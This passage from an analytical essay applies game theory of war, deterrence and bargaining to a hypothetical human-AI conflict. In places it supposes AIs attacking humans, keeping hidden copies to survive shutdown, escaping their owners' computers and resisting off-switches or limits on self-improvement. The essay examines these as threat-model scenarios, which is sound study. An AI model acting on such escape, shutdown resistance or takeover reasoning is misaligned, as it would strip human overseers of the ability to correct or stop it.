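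Bressler and colleagues use γ = 0.5, δ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.5 in one of their proofs. With these values, if m is 0.7 and both states spend 20 percent of their resources on arms, the present value of peace to each is (0.8 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.9) = 10.5. A state planning an attack would do best to put everything into arms for one period. It would win with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78, and victory would be worth 13.5, so attacking would also be worth 10.5. Spending 20 percent is therefore just enough to deter attack. If offense were slightly stronger, the states would need more arms, which would lower the value of peace and make attack more tempting in comparison. Above about m = 0.72, no amount of arms spending deters attack, and peace fails even though defense still has the advantage.

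### Why welfare falls and then rises

Bressler and colleagues measure welfare as the present value of the two states' expected payoffs, accounting for the chance that either is eliminated. Three effects produce their U-shaped curve.

While peace holds, stronger offense requires more spending on arms, so welfare falls. This is the left side of the U.

Once war is unavoidable, the amount each state spends on it depends on how much an extra unit of arms improves its chances. That improvement is largest when m is 1. If m is very high, being the attacker matters much more than having the larger army, so states that put some weight on present consumption spend less. Napoleon, for example, attacked Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men he had assembled to invade Britain, and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia was harder to attack, and in 1812 he spent half a year preparing an army of 685,000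 before he invaded.

The last effect concerns the length of wars. Bressler and colleagues divide a war into operations that each cost k and end in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), after which another operation follows. The expected cost of the war is then k(m + 1)/m. That is 10k when m is 1/9, 2k when m is 1, and about 1.1k when m is 9. (One equation in their draft has the fraction upside down, which would make stronger offense raise the cost, but their explanation and a later proof fit the version given here.)

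Victory also permanently ends the need to spend on arms, which can make a decisive war better than a peace that requires heavy military spending. Coe, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, had already argued that some wars leave both sides better off, in expectation, than an expensive peace. Bressler and colleagues show how a shift toward offense could move two states from such a peace to such a war. They point to Japan, where more than a century of fighting among warlords ended after a few of them built permanent armies and used siege cannons to take castles quickly.

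### Conditions under which the result fails

The average payoff per state can start rising again without returning to its original level. The payoffs below come from solving the version of the model with a fixed cost of war for two sets of parameter values. Both sets have γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and an unarmed peace would be worth 12.5.

| m | Costly conquest (c = 0.5, ℓ = 0.5) | Cheap conquest (c = 0.1, ℓ = 1) |
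|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace with 1% on arms: 12.4 | Peace with 9% on arms: 11.6 |
| 0.2 | Peace with 2% on arms: 12.3 | Peace with 23% on arms: 10.2 |
| 0.7 | Peace with 20% on arms: 10.5 | War: 11.0 |
| 1 | War: 6.75 | War: 11.0 |
| Extremely large | War: close to 7.75 | War: close to 12.0 |

When conquest causes large losses, stronger offense improves the outcome of a war only from 6.75 to about 7.75, and every peaceful outcome in the column is still better than every war. When conquest causes small losses, a large shift toward offense can make both states better off than in an armed peace.

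The dividing line is simple when offense is extremely strong. War then beats an armed peace only if

2x > c + δ(1 − ℓ),

where x is the share each state spends on arms in peace. The left side is the combined saving on arms, and the right side reflects the cost of war and the value lost when a conqueror cares less about the conquered territory than its former owners did. For the costly-conquest values, x would have to exceed 47.5 percent, but peace at those values never requires more than about 27 percent.

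Bressler and colleagues use these same values to argue that war can be the better outcome. Their numerical check is wrong because it uses 13.5 instead of 1.35 in the inequality and compares both states' combined payoff from peace with one state's payoff from war. Their general claim that a shift toward offense can raise welfare still holds, as the cheap-conquest column shows, but only under more favorable conditions than their example suggests.

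The curve can also flatten when states are patient. If states value the future almost as much as the present, they spend everything they have on winning a war, however strong offense is. Stronger offense then brings no benefit if the cost of war is fixed. Bressler and colleagues get the U-shape for patient states only by also assuming that stronger offense makes wars shorter.

If the cost of war is high enough, attack is never worthwhile, whatever the value of m. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition, and in the full model it holds when c > γ/2 + δℓ. They suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position, which could keep the peace even if AI-enabled weapons strengthened offense. But this depends on the source of the cost, because stronger offense removes the cost of long campaigns, though it need not reduce the cost of retaliation that an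 attacker cannot prevent. With k = 0.5 and the costly-conquest values for everything else, the condition rules out attack only while m is below 2.5.

The right side of the U also requires victory to be final. The model has only two states, so the winner has no remaining rival and can stop paying for arms. One of the paper's own cases casts doubt on this assumption. After Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified Japan in 1590, he had a huge idle army and had promised his followers further conquests. In 1592 he invaded Korea, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. With three or more powers, a victor may have to keep its army or use it again.

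Leaders can also be wrong about m. Bressler and colleagues list wars that governments expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. If leaders attack because they think m is high when it is close to 1, they get the most destructive kind of war in the model. The ranking of strong offense as second best is therefore a poor guide for a government that has to estimate the balance in advance.

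Finally, the model holds m fixed regardless of how much the states spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that in simple models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favors offense at first and defense later. If that is right, two states that increase their spending together could start out unable to deter each other and end up able to. A model with a constant m cannot show this shift, because doubling both sides' arms leaves the attacker's chance of winning unchanged.

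## Adding the order of moves, retaliation and fear of being attacked

In a table like Salib and Goldstein's, both sides choose at the same moment, so it can show that a side has an incentive to attack, but not that it has an incentive to attack before the other side does. To predict a race to strike, a modeler has to specify who moves when, what each side can see of the other's move, and whether the victim of an attack can retaliate.

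### Offense advantage without first-strike advantage, and the reverse

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy objected that writers were using "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, which had caused a lot of confusion. Among other things, he recommended keeping the incentive to strike first separate from the other meanings.

An advantage for offense and an advantage for striking first can each exist without the other. In nuclear deterrence, Jervis's example, offense is overwhelming but neither side gains by going first. For the reverse case, imagine two countries that keep their bombers in the open on a few airfields, with a border so well fortified that any invasion would fail. Whichever country bombs the other's airfields first destroys the enemy air force and keeps its own. Striking first is therefore much better than being struck first, although neither country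 can conquer the other.

The two advantages still tend to go together. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a surprise attack may shift the ratio of forces in the attacker's favor, but the attacker gains little from this unless offense is strong enough to exploit it. Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and he lists larger first-strike advantages among ten effects of strong offense. The MIT notes add that real first-move advantages are very rare, though states often believe they face large ones.

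### The published game with moves in turn

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are T = 5000, R = 3000, P = 1000 and S = 0. Suppose now that A moves first and B sees A's move before choosing. We solve this game by working backward from B's decision, because A can predict what B will do.

Take first the case in which nobody can answer an attack.

1. If A waits, B chooses between attacking for 5000 and waiting for 3000. B attacks, and A gets 0.
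2. If A attacks, B can do nothing, and A gets 5000.
3. A therefore attacks.

Now let the victim always be able to reply, and let a reply give both sides the payoff from mutual attack.

1. If A attacks, B gets 1000 by replying and 0 by doing nothing. B replies, so A's attack earns A only 1000.
2. If A waits and B attacks, A replies for the same reason, so B's attack earns B only 1000. B prefers the 3000 it gets by waiting.
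3. A therefore gets 3000 by waiting and 1000 by attacking, so A waits, and B does too.

The four payoffs are the same in both games, but the simultaneous game ends in war and the sequential game ends in peace. In the simultaneous game, P > S was the defensive reason to attack. In the sequential game, it makes retaliation credible, because a victim would rather fight back than submit. The first-strike advantage also disappears, since a side gets 1000 whether it strikes first or is struck first.

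Peace requires both sides to be able to reply. If only one side can, war results, even when that side would have preferred peace.

| Who can answer an attack | What happens when A moves first | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A attacks | 5000, 0 |
| Only A | A attacks | 5000, 0 |
| Only B | A attacks and B replies | 1000, 1000 |
| Both | Both wait | 3000, 3000 |

In the third row, A attacks although it knows that B will retaliate. Attacking leaves A with 1000, whereas if A waited, B would attack and leave it with nothing. To show that the threat of human retaliation would deter AIs, a modeler therefore also has to work out what the AIs would get if they waited.

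The ability to reply may also be uncertain. Let s be the probability that a victim can still reply after an attack. An attacker then expects 1000s + 5000(1 − s), which is less than the 3000 from peace when s is above 0.5. In general, peace requires

s > (T − R) / (T − P)

for both sides. At s = 0.6, striking first is worth 2600 and being struck first is worth 600. That is a large first-strike advantage, yet both sides wait, because peace is worth more than either.

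Salib and Goldstein effectively assume that s is zero for a one-sided attack, because in their model a successful attack permanently disempowers the victim. Whether that is realistic depends on details the matrix leaves out. An AI with copies on computers that its owner cannot find might survive an attempt to shut it down. Humans might still be able to cut electricity to data centers after a cyberattack. Either side would also have to notice the attack and identify the attacker while it could still respond.

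### Second-strike forces and crisis stability

A second strike is retaliation by a side that has already been attacked. Nuclear strategists have spent decades studying how to preserve the ability to carry one out. In the early 1950s, the United States kept its bombers and atomic bombs at a few crowded airfields, where a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed most of them. Proposed solutions included protecting the bombers and launching them before an expected attack arrived. Launching early would have made any false alarm far more dangerous.

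Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to strike first out of fear that the other is about to. Submarines are hard to find, so their missiles are likely to survive an attack, and a government that has them can take the time to check a warning before acting on it. A government whose missiles are exposed may have only minutes to use them. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

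Larger arsenals can make a crisis more stable. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first edition 1960) argued that concern about surprise attack could reverse the usual case for a low treaty limit on both sides' missiles. Suppose, as an invented example, that each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground, and that ten survivors are enough for a devastating reply. If each side has 20 missiles and one fires them all, ten of the victim's survive, which is only just enough. If the attacker has secretly built another 20, it can fire twice at each target, and only five survive. With a limit of 200, the same cheating would leave about 95. The higher limit makes a small violation, or a small error in counting, much less dangerous.

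A victim's ability to survive an attack does not deter it if the victim would rather not retaliate. In the chicken matrix given earlier, mutual attack was worth 0 and being attacked without replying was worth 500. A victim with those payoffs yields, so an attacker who knows this attacks and gets 5000. The more destructive a modeler makes mutual war, the lower its payoff P and the less believable the threat of deliberate retaliation.

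Schelling answered that a threat can work without anyone deciding to carry it out. If a passenger threatens to tip a rowing boat over and drown everyone, the others will not believe him, but rocking the boat puts them all at real risk. American troops in Europe might deter in a similar way, since a war there could get out of control even if both governments tried to contain it. In the chicken matrix, suppose an attack leads to mutual war with probability r because of panic, accident or loss of control. The attacker expects 5000(1 − r), so peace is better once r exceeds 0.4. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* formalizes this idea with two states that might fight a conventional war over an asset that neither would start a nuclear war to win. Their conventional forces affect both who would win and how likely the fighting is to become nuclear.

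### Reciprocal fear and the threshold for attacking

So far, each side has known exactly what the other would do. Schelling introduced fear with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Business partners have the same problem when they suspect each other of planning to run off with the firm's money.

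This is an assurance game, where R > T and P > S. What a side should do depends on q, the probability it assigns to an attack by the other side. Waiting is worth (1 − q)R + qS, and attacking is worth (1 − q)T + qP. Attacking is better when

q(P − S) > (1 − q)(R − T),

which means that q exceeds the threshold

q* = (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

R − T is the cost of attacking a side that would have remained peaceful, and P − S is the cost of waiting for a side that attacks. A low q* means that a little suspicion is enough to start a war. (In chicken, both differences are negative and the rule reverses, so a side attacks only if it thinks the other is unlikely to.)

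The assurance game from the earlier formula shows how sensitive the threshold is. In that game, V = 6000, D1 = 2000 and D2 = 2500, so R = 3000 and P = 1750.

| a | T | S | R − T | P − S | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2400 | 1600 | 600 | 150 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 2600 | 1400 | 400 | 350 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 2800 | 1200 | 200 | 550 | 27% |
| 0.74 | 2960 | 1040 | 40 | 710 | 5% |

All four rows are assurance games with the same two equilibria, but q* falls from 80 percent to about 27 percent when a rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Two sides that each put the chance of attack at 40 percent would stay at peace when a is 0.6 and fight when a is 0.7. A modeler who reports only that the game is an assurance game therefore leaves out how much mistrust it would take to break the peace.

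Schelling asked whether such fears could compound between rational players. He gave mutual peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, mutual attack 0, and being surprised −0.5, which puts q* at 50 percent. He then assumed that each side had some fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a mistake or an accident, and that both sides knew these chances.

He found that fear either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war certain. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, each sees that this is too low to justify an attack and that the other side has reached the same conclusion. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defense, the first side expects this, and both attack.

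The same thing happens when the players take turns, except that the risks from later turns add up. A 2 percent chance of an irrational attack at each of 35 turns gives about a 51 percent chance of at least one attack. That is above the threshold, so whoever moves first attacks immediately. A risk that looks tolerable in one round can thus cause a war at the start of a long game, if the players expect nothing to reduce it.

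Schelling also found that a side can benefit from losing its ability to surprise the other. Suppose the other side has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally. The first side's threshold for attacking is 50 percent, so it attacks. If its attacks could never achieve surprise, attacking a peaceful opponent would be worth 0 instead of 0.5, and its threshold would rise to 67 percent. It would then wait, and both sides would be better off. Schelling therefore thought a country might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

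### How warning systems can make fear compound

Fear compounds if it changes how likely a side is to attack by mistake. A nervous householder who confronts a burglar may shoot without having decided to, and his nervousness makes the burglar nervous too. Schelling showed that rational governments can get into the same spiral through their warning systems.

A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more worried about a surprise attack will usually act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it launches on a false alarm. The other government is then in greater danger and may also start acting on weaker evidence. Depending on how strongly each responds, the risk of war either settles at a higher level or keeps rising.

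Both governments would be safer if they agreed to require stronger evidence of an attack before responding. But such an agreement is hard to verify because it concerns future decisions, and inspecting a radar does not show how long a commander will wait to be sure. Better technology does not always make the governments safer either, because a government may use it to gain more protection against surprise while accepting more false alarms.

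Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied a version of the threshold to American weapons policy. He called it the "critical risk", the probability of an American strike at which the Soviet Union would be indifferent between striking and waiting. In his version, a side that strikes always does so first, so P equals T and the threshold becomes (R − T)/(R − S).

His example was a proposal to put missiles on exposed, fixed launchers in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy the missiles before they were used, so deploying them would make a Soviet first strike only slightly less attractive. But an American first strike would do much more damage, so the Soviet Union would have more to lose by waiting, and its critical risk would fall. The United States would have more to gain by striking first, so its critical risk would fall too, and Soviet leaders could see this.

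Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union values peace at 100, striking first at 60 and being struck first at 0. Its critical risk is 40 percent. If the missiles in Europe lower the value of striking first to 58 and of being struck first to −60, the critical risk falls to about 26 percent. If the United States instead buys submarines that lower the value of striking first to 10 and leave the value of being struck first at 0, the critical risk rises to 90 percent. Both purchases add to the American arsenal, but only the submarines make the Soviet Union less likely to attack out of fear.

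### When larger arsenals make peace less stable

Schelling's finding that fear does not compound by itself depends on the assumption that two players will confidently choose mutual peace if both see that it is the best outcome for both. He recognized that this assumption was open to question. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, working paper 2008, journal version 2010) drops it by letting the players have slightly different information about how much peace is worth.

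In their model, two groups decide in each period whether to attack, and an attack by either ends the peace for good. If both know the exact value of lasting peace, R, then peace can last whenever R is at least T for each group. P and S do not matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium neither group expects to be attacked.

Now let each group receive its own estimate of the value of peace, with a small error. A group whose estimate is very low attacks, because it expects to gain even against a peaceful opponent. A group with a slightly higher estimate would prefer peace, but it worries that the other's estimate was lower, so it may attack as well. This reasoning spreads upward to groups with still higher estimates. It stops at an estimate where a group that thinks the other is about equally likely to attack or wait is itself willing to wait. With identical groups, peace therefore requires q*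 to be above 50 percent, or

R − T > P − S.

The condition still applies as the errors shrink toward zero. In the table of thresholds above, peace passes this test at a = 0.6, where 600 is more than 150, and fails it at a = 0.7, where 200 is less than 550. Peace stops passing at a = 0.656, well below the 0.75 at which the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Between those values, peace is an equilibrium only if both sides share precise knowledge of what peace is worth. Even below 0.656, peace isn't guaranteed, because a group that is sure the other will attack should still attack.

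Adding weapons to both sides makes every kind of war worse, so T, P and S all fall. With complete information, only T matters, so adding weapons always helps to keep the peace. But under what Chassang and Padro i Miquel call strategic risk, peace requires R to be greater than T + P − S. If weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt the attacker, S falls by more than T and P combined, and peace becomes harder to keep. The figures below are invented, with R at 3000 throughout.

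| Arsenals on both sides | T | P | S | T + P − S | q* | Does peace pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2500 | 1500 | 1200 | 2800 | 63% | Yes |
| Medium | 2400 | 1400 | 600 | 3200 | 43% | No |
| Very large | 500 | 300 | 200 | 600 | 96% | Yes |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers and that the spread of semi-automatic weapons has fueled civil wars in Africa. The model can fit both, but it could also fit other patterns, because the result depends on how damage grows with the number of weapons. Their conclusion about very large arsenals also assumes that, as arsenals grow, being attacked by surprise eventually becomes hardly worse than fighting from the start. This is reasonable if a war would destroy everything or if the victim could always retaliate, but it fails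 if a larger arsenal allows one side to disarm the other.

Inequality has a similarly mixed effect. With unequal groups, the test is whether the product of the two sides' R − T values exceeds the product of their P − S values. A much stronger side loses little by being surprised, and a much weaker side gains little by striking first, so both may have less reason to attack out of fear. Peace can then hold between unequal groups where equal ones would fight. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. If T exceeds R for the stronger side, as it did for humans in the earlier unequal example, removing fear does not prevent war.

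The prospect of outside help can also reduce fear. Expecting peacekeepers to arrive after a delay may encourage a purely opportunistic attacker, because the war would be shorter. But their arrival limits how much the victim of a surprise attack can lose. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that even late intervention helps prevent war when the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse relative to the attacker's. It can make war more likely when victims can recover and retaliate effectively.

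### Conflicts driven by fear and conflicts driven by confidence

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) examine when the prospect of aggression makes a side more aggressive and when it makes that side back down. In their model, two players divide a territory, and each can challenge the other by moving forces into part of it. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight, and the challenger may be more likely to win because it moved first. If both challenge, they fight.

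A larger first-mover advantage makes conflict more likely. When this advantage is large and war would do little harm, the game resembles a stag hunt, and players challenge because they fear being challenged. When war would do great harm, the game resembles chicken, and players challenge because they expect the other to concede. Making war more harmful can therefore increase the risk of conflict, because players become more likely to concede, which encourages their opponents to challenge them. Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why there were so many provocations during the Cold War, including Khrushchev's support for Cuba in 1960.

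Whether a conflict resembles a stag hunt or a game of chicken matters for preventing war. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that extremists could start a conflict in a stag hunt by sending messages that frightened both sides. Extremists could not do this in chicken, but pacifists could prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

Baliga and Sjöström's link between costly war and the game of chicken depends on players being able to concede. A player that makes no challenge can always avoid war by giving up territory. They note that if players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, a high cost of war and a large first-mover advantage could produce the fear-driven game. Salib and Goldstein's attacks are of this kind, since they leave the victim nothing to concede. A modeler who defines attacks this way cannot assume that making war more costly will lead a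 frightened side to back down.

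## Checking whether the two sides could bargain instead

In the games so far, each side can only attack or wait, whereas real opponents can also bargain. Because fighting destroys things that both sides want, some division of those things should leave each better off than a war would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that an explanation of war between rational states is incomplete until it shows what stopped them from agreeing on such a division. A modeler whose game ends in mutual attack also needs to explain why the two sides didn't reach an agreement.

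### The bargaining range

Fearon's example has two players dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 in total, A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B, so both sides prefer peace if A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the total cost of war. If A is stronger, p is higher and A can demand a larger share, but the width of the range stays the same.

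The result assumes that the two sides agree on the odds of winning, that neither enjoys gambling, and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a deal better than war exists even when the last two assumptions fail. War is a destructive lottery, so both sides would do better to hold a peaceful one with the same odds. But the loser might then fight anyway. Similarly, arbitration saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

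Fearon concluded that rational states fail to reach a deal for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it. Or they may have a commitment problem, meaning that both prefer some deal to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

### How a first-strike advantage closes the range

A first-strike advantage can create a commitment problem. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and ps its chance if B strikes first. A will keep the peace only if its share x is at least pf − cA. B wins with probability 1 − ps when it strikes first, so it will keep the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − ps − cB. That means A's share can be no more than ps + cB. A division that satisfies both sides exists only if

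pf − cA ≤ ps + cB,

which is the same as pf − ps ≤ cA + cB. The gain in A's odds from striking first instead of second must not exceed the total cost of war.

Suppose each side's cost is 0.1. If pf is 0.55 and ps is 0.45, A needs at least 0.45 and B will let it have up to 0.55, so both would accept a split in that range. If pf is 0.7 and ps is 0.3, A needs at least 0.6 but B will let it have only 0.4. An equal split would still give each side 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it could expect if both attacked at the same time, but either side could expect 0.6 by breaking the agreement and striking first.

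This applies when "offense advantage" means that attacking improves a side's odds. Fearon considered two other meanings. If attacking is merely cheaper than defending, the bargaining range narrows but no commitment problem arises. If offensive weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely than stalemate, the range may widen, because states that care most about survival will find war more dangerous.

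Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he found no sign that they thought one side would want to attack however they settled their disputes. They had been living at peace with the same weapons. This argument is less reassuring about AI, because the sides might have little experience of peace with the new technology.

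He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems more dangerous. In the case where pf is 0.55 and ps is 0.45, suppose each side overestimates its chance of winning by 0.06. Each now thinks it would win with probability 0.61 by striking first, so each demands at least 0.51, and no division can satisfy both. Without the first-strike advantage, the same overconfidence would lead each side to demand only 0.46.

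### Bargaining in the human-AI matrix

In Salib and Goldstein's matrix, peace is worth 6,000 in total and an unopposed attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. To remove both sides' reason to attack, a deal would have to give each side at least 5,000, or 10,000 in total. Even in the variant where an unopposed attack is worth 3,999, the two sides would need 7,998. Adding offers to this game would therefore not produce peace.

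When the sides are identical, unequal divisions never help, because giving more to one side leaves less for the other, so the threshold in the earlier formula stays at a = 0.6. When the sides differ, an unequal peace can prevent a war that a modeler would predict by assuming an equal one. In the earlier unequal example, humans attacked because they expected 4500 from an attack and only 3000 from peace. An attack by the AIs would have been worth 1500 to them. If they accepted 1500 in peace and left 4500 to humans, neither side would gain by attacking, and the AIs would have three times the 500 they could expect after a human attack. No other division would work, because these two amounts add up to exactly the 6000 available in peace.

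### Preventive war without a first-strike advantage

The preventive motive can lead to war even if the odds of winning do not depend on who attacks. Suppose humans would win a war against AIs with probability 0.8 today, but 0.4 once the AIs have improved. A war at either time would destroy a fifth of everything. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the short period before the AIs improve.

Humans can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original total if they fight now. If they wait, the AIs could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war and will accept no less in a peaceful deal. That would leave humans with at most 0.52, so they attack now.

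Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the AIs 0.3 permanently to a war today. Humans would get 0.7 instead of an expected 0.64, and the AIs would get 0.3 instead of an expected 0.16. But the AIs cannot commit in advance to keeping the deal, and once they could get 0.48 by fighting, they would have no reason to settle for 0.3.

Powell derives a general condition for players who care enough about the future. If the rising side's chance of winning will increase by Δ, and war destroys a share d of everything, the declining side attacks when

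Δ(1 − d) > d.

When d is 0.2, an increase of more than 0.25 is enough. Speed also matters, because if the AIs improved slowly, they could concede an especially large share to humans during the years of growth, and that share might be worth more to humans than fighting.

In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offers and so keeps what the two sides save by avoiding war. Fearon lets the rising side set the terms, which makes war much easier to start. If A is rising, with a chance of winning of p₁ now and p₂ later, B attacks when

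δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the discount factor. Suppose δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.2, and war costs each side as much as one period's worth of everything in dispute. B then attacks if A's chance will rise above about 0.23. If B could set the later terms instead, A's chance would have to rise above about 0.43. A modeler who finds a strong preventive motive should therefore check who makes the offers.

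Writers on international relations call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian's claim that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's fear of it, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. In Fearon's account, though, the declining side may fear only the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon did not think it was enough to cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

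An offense advantage makes the preventive motive more dangerous. If the humans' chance of winning in the human-AI example falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, and neither side gains from striking first, humans expect 0.64 from war today and can keep up to 0.68 by waiting, so a deal is possible. If striking first adds 0.05 to either side's chance of winning, humans can expect 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 by attacking today. The AIs will later be able to expect 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 by attacking, so humans can keep at most 0.64 by waiting, and they attack. Neither the decline nor the first-strike advantage would have caused war alone.

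A first-strike advantage adds to the effect of a power shift because, as Powell points out, it is itself a kind of power shift. A side that negotiates gives the other a chance to strike first, which weakens its own position. If offense also makes wars shorter and less destructive, the danger grows further. Powell's threshold for Δ falls from 0.25 to about 0.11 when war destroys a tenth of everything instead of a fifth.

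The first-strike advantage also gives the rising side a reason to attack early. Without that advantage, weak AIs that expected a human attack would gain nothing by starting the war themselves.

### Goldstein's argument that humans and AIs would bargain badly

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to humans and AIs with roughly human-level abilities and conflicting goals. He argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be larger than between states. He relies on theory and comparisons with human wars because there is no history of such bargaining to study.

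(Anyone using the formulas in his preprint should correct one of them. Goldstein says that the two sides could agree on a share between p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), but the second expression is the least that B will accept, not the most that A can get. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.2, both expressions equal 0.4, which would leave no room for a deal. A's share can actually be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.)

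One obstacle to bargaining is disagreement about who would win. Governments often know what weapons their rivals have bought and how those rivals fought in earlier wars, but humans and AIs would have no earlier war to learn from. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of military victory, and developers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals. The fighting might also be over computer networks instead of territory, and biological weapons might not harm the AIs.

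Goldstein recognizes that two sides can be very uncertain and still agree on the odds, so he adds reasons to expect disagreement. AIs may analyze evidence differently from people, either side may bluff, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile and so put their own chance of winning close to 1.

That last point partly conflicts with the preventive motive. People who are sure that AIs will never threaten them may offer too little in a negotiation, but they also have no reason to attack before the AIs grow stronger. Correcting their mistake could make a deal easier or give them a motive for preventive war. In Powell's account of the 1930s, better information about Hitler's aims made Britain more willing to fight, because it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

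Sharing accurate information may also be dangerous. A side loses more by showing what it can do when its attack depends more on surprise. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan knew better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight. Fearon notes that Japan could not simply tell Russia, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Similarly, an AI that proved it could escape from its owner's computers would show the owner which weakness to fix.

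Goldstein's argument about shifting power is stronger. States usually gain on one another over years or decades, but AIs could improve quickly as developers spend more on computing power and data. Some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may help design their successors. If so, their chance of winning could easily rise by more than the thresholds calculated above.

Those calculations assume the growth will happen anyway. Unlike Sparta, which could not control how fast Athens grew, people decide whether to train more capable AIs, so they may be able to stop or slow the power shift without attacking existing AIs. Fearon notes that a rising state can also have reason to limit its own strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. An AI might accept limits for the same reason, though somebody would have to check that it kept to them and that no other developer ignored them.

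### Bargains over off-switches and self-improvement

Some concessions themselves change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Goldstein sees the same problem in negotiations over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off switch for the AIs. He thinks neither issue has an obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement would make the AIs somewhat more powerful.

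A limited increase in strength may be acceptable, though. Powell reports a later result by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. If small concessions cause only small changes in strength, the states never fight. One side gives ground gradually, and at each step it does no worse than it would by going to war. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in strength. If war destroys a fixed share d of everything, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee fighting, which is 0.25 when d is 0.2.

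An off-switch could easily cause such a jump. An AI with a 40 percent chance of winning a war would have almost none after accepting a switch that always worked. Computing power is easier to divide, so people could allow an AI a little more at a time. Goldstein's argument therefore works better for off-switches than for self-improvement, unless a small increase in computing power can cause a sudden leap in ability.

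### Limits on fighting

Goldstein also expects humans and AIs to have trouble keeping a war limited. Human enemies have often relied on focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognize, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling argued that such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could offer to spare in return for the same treatment.

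Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. By the earlier formula, a side should abandon restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to abandon it too. Fearon doubted that two sides who could talk would fail to coordinate in such a game. The earlier work on strategic risk gives less reason for confidence that they would succeed, and these payoffs are exactly on its dividing line.

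The lack of focal points could make a human-AI war worse but also less likely to begin. If both sides expect any war to become total, they expect it to cost more, which widens the bargaining range. A modeler who includes the lack of focal points should therefore raise the cost of war as well as the chance of escalation.

### Whether humans and AIs could make and verify a deal

Even with a wide bargaining range, each side has to be able to make the deal and check that the other keeps it. Salib and Goldstein point out that courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Each side would therefore have to prefer keeping the deal at every stage, as in Fearon's condition.

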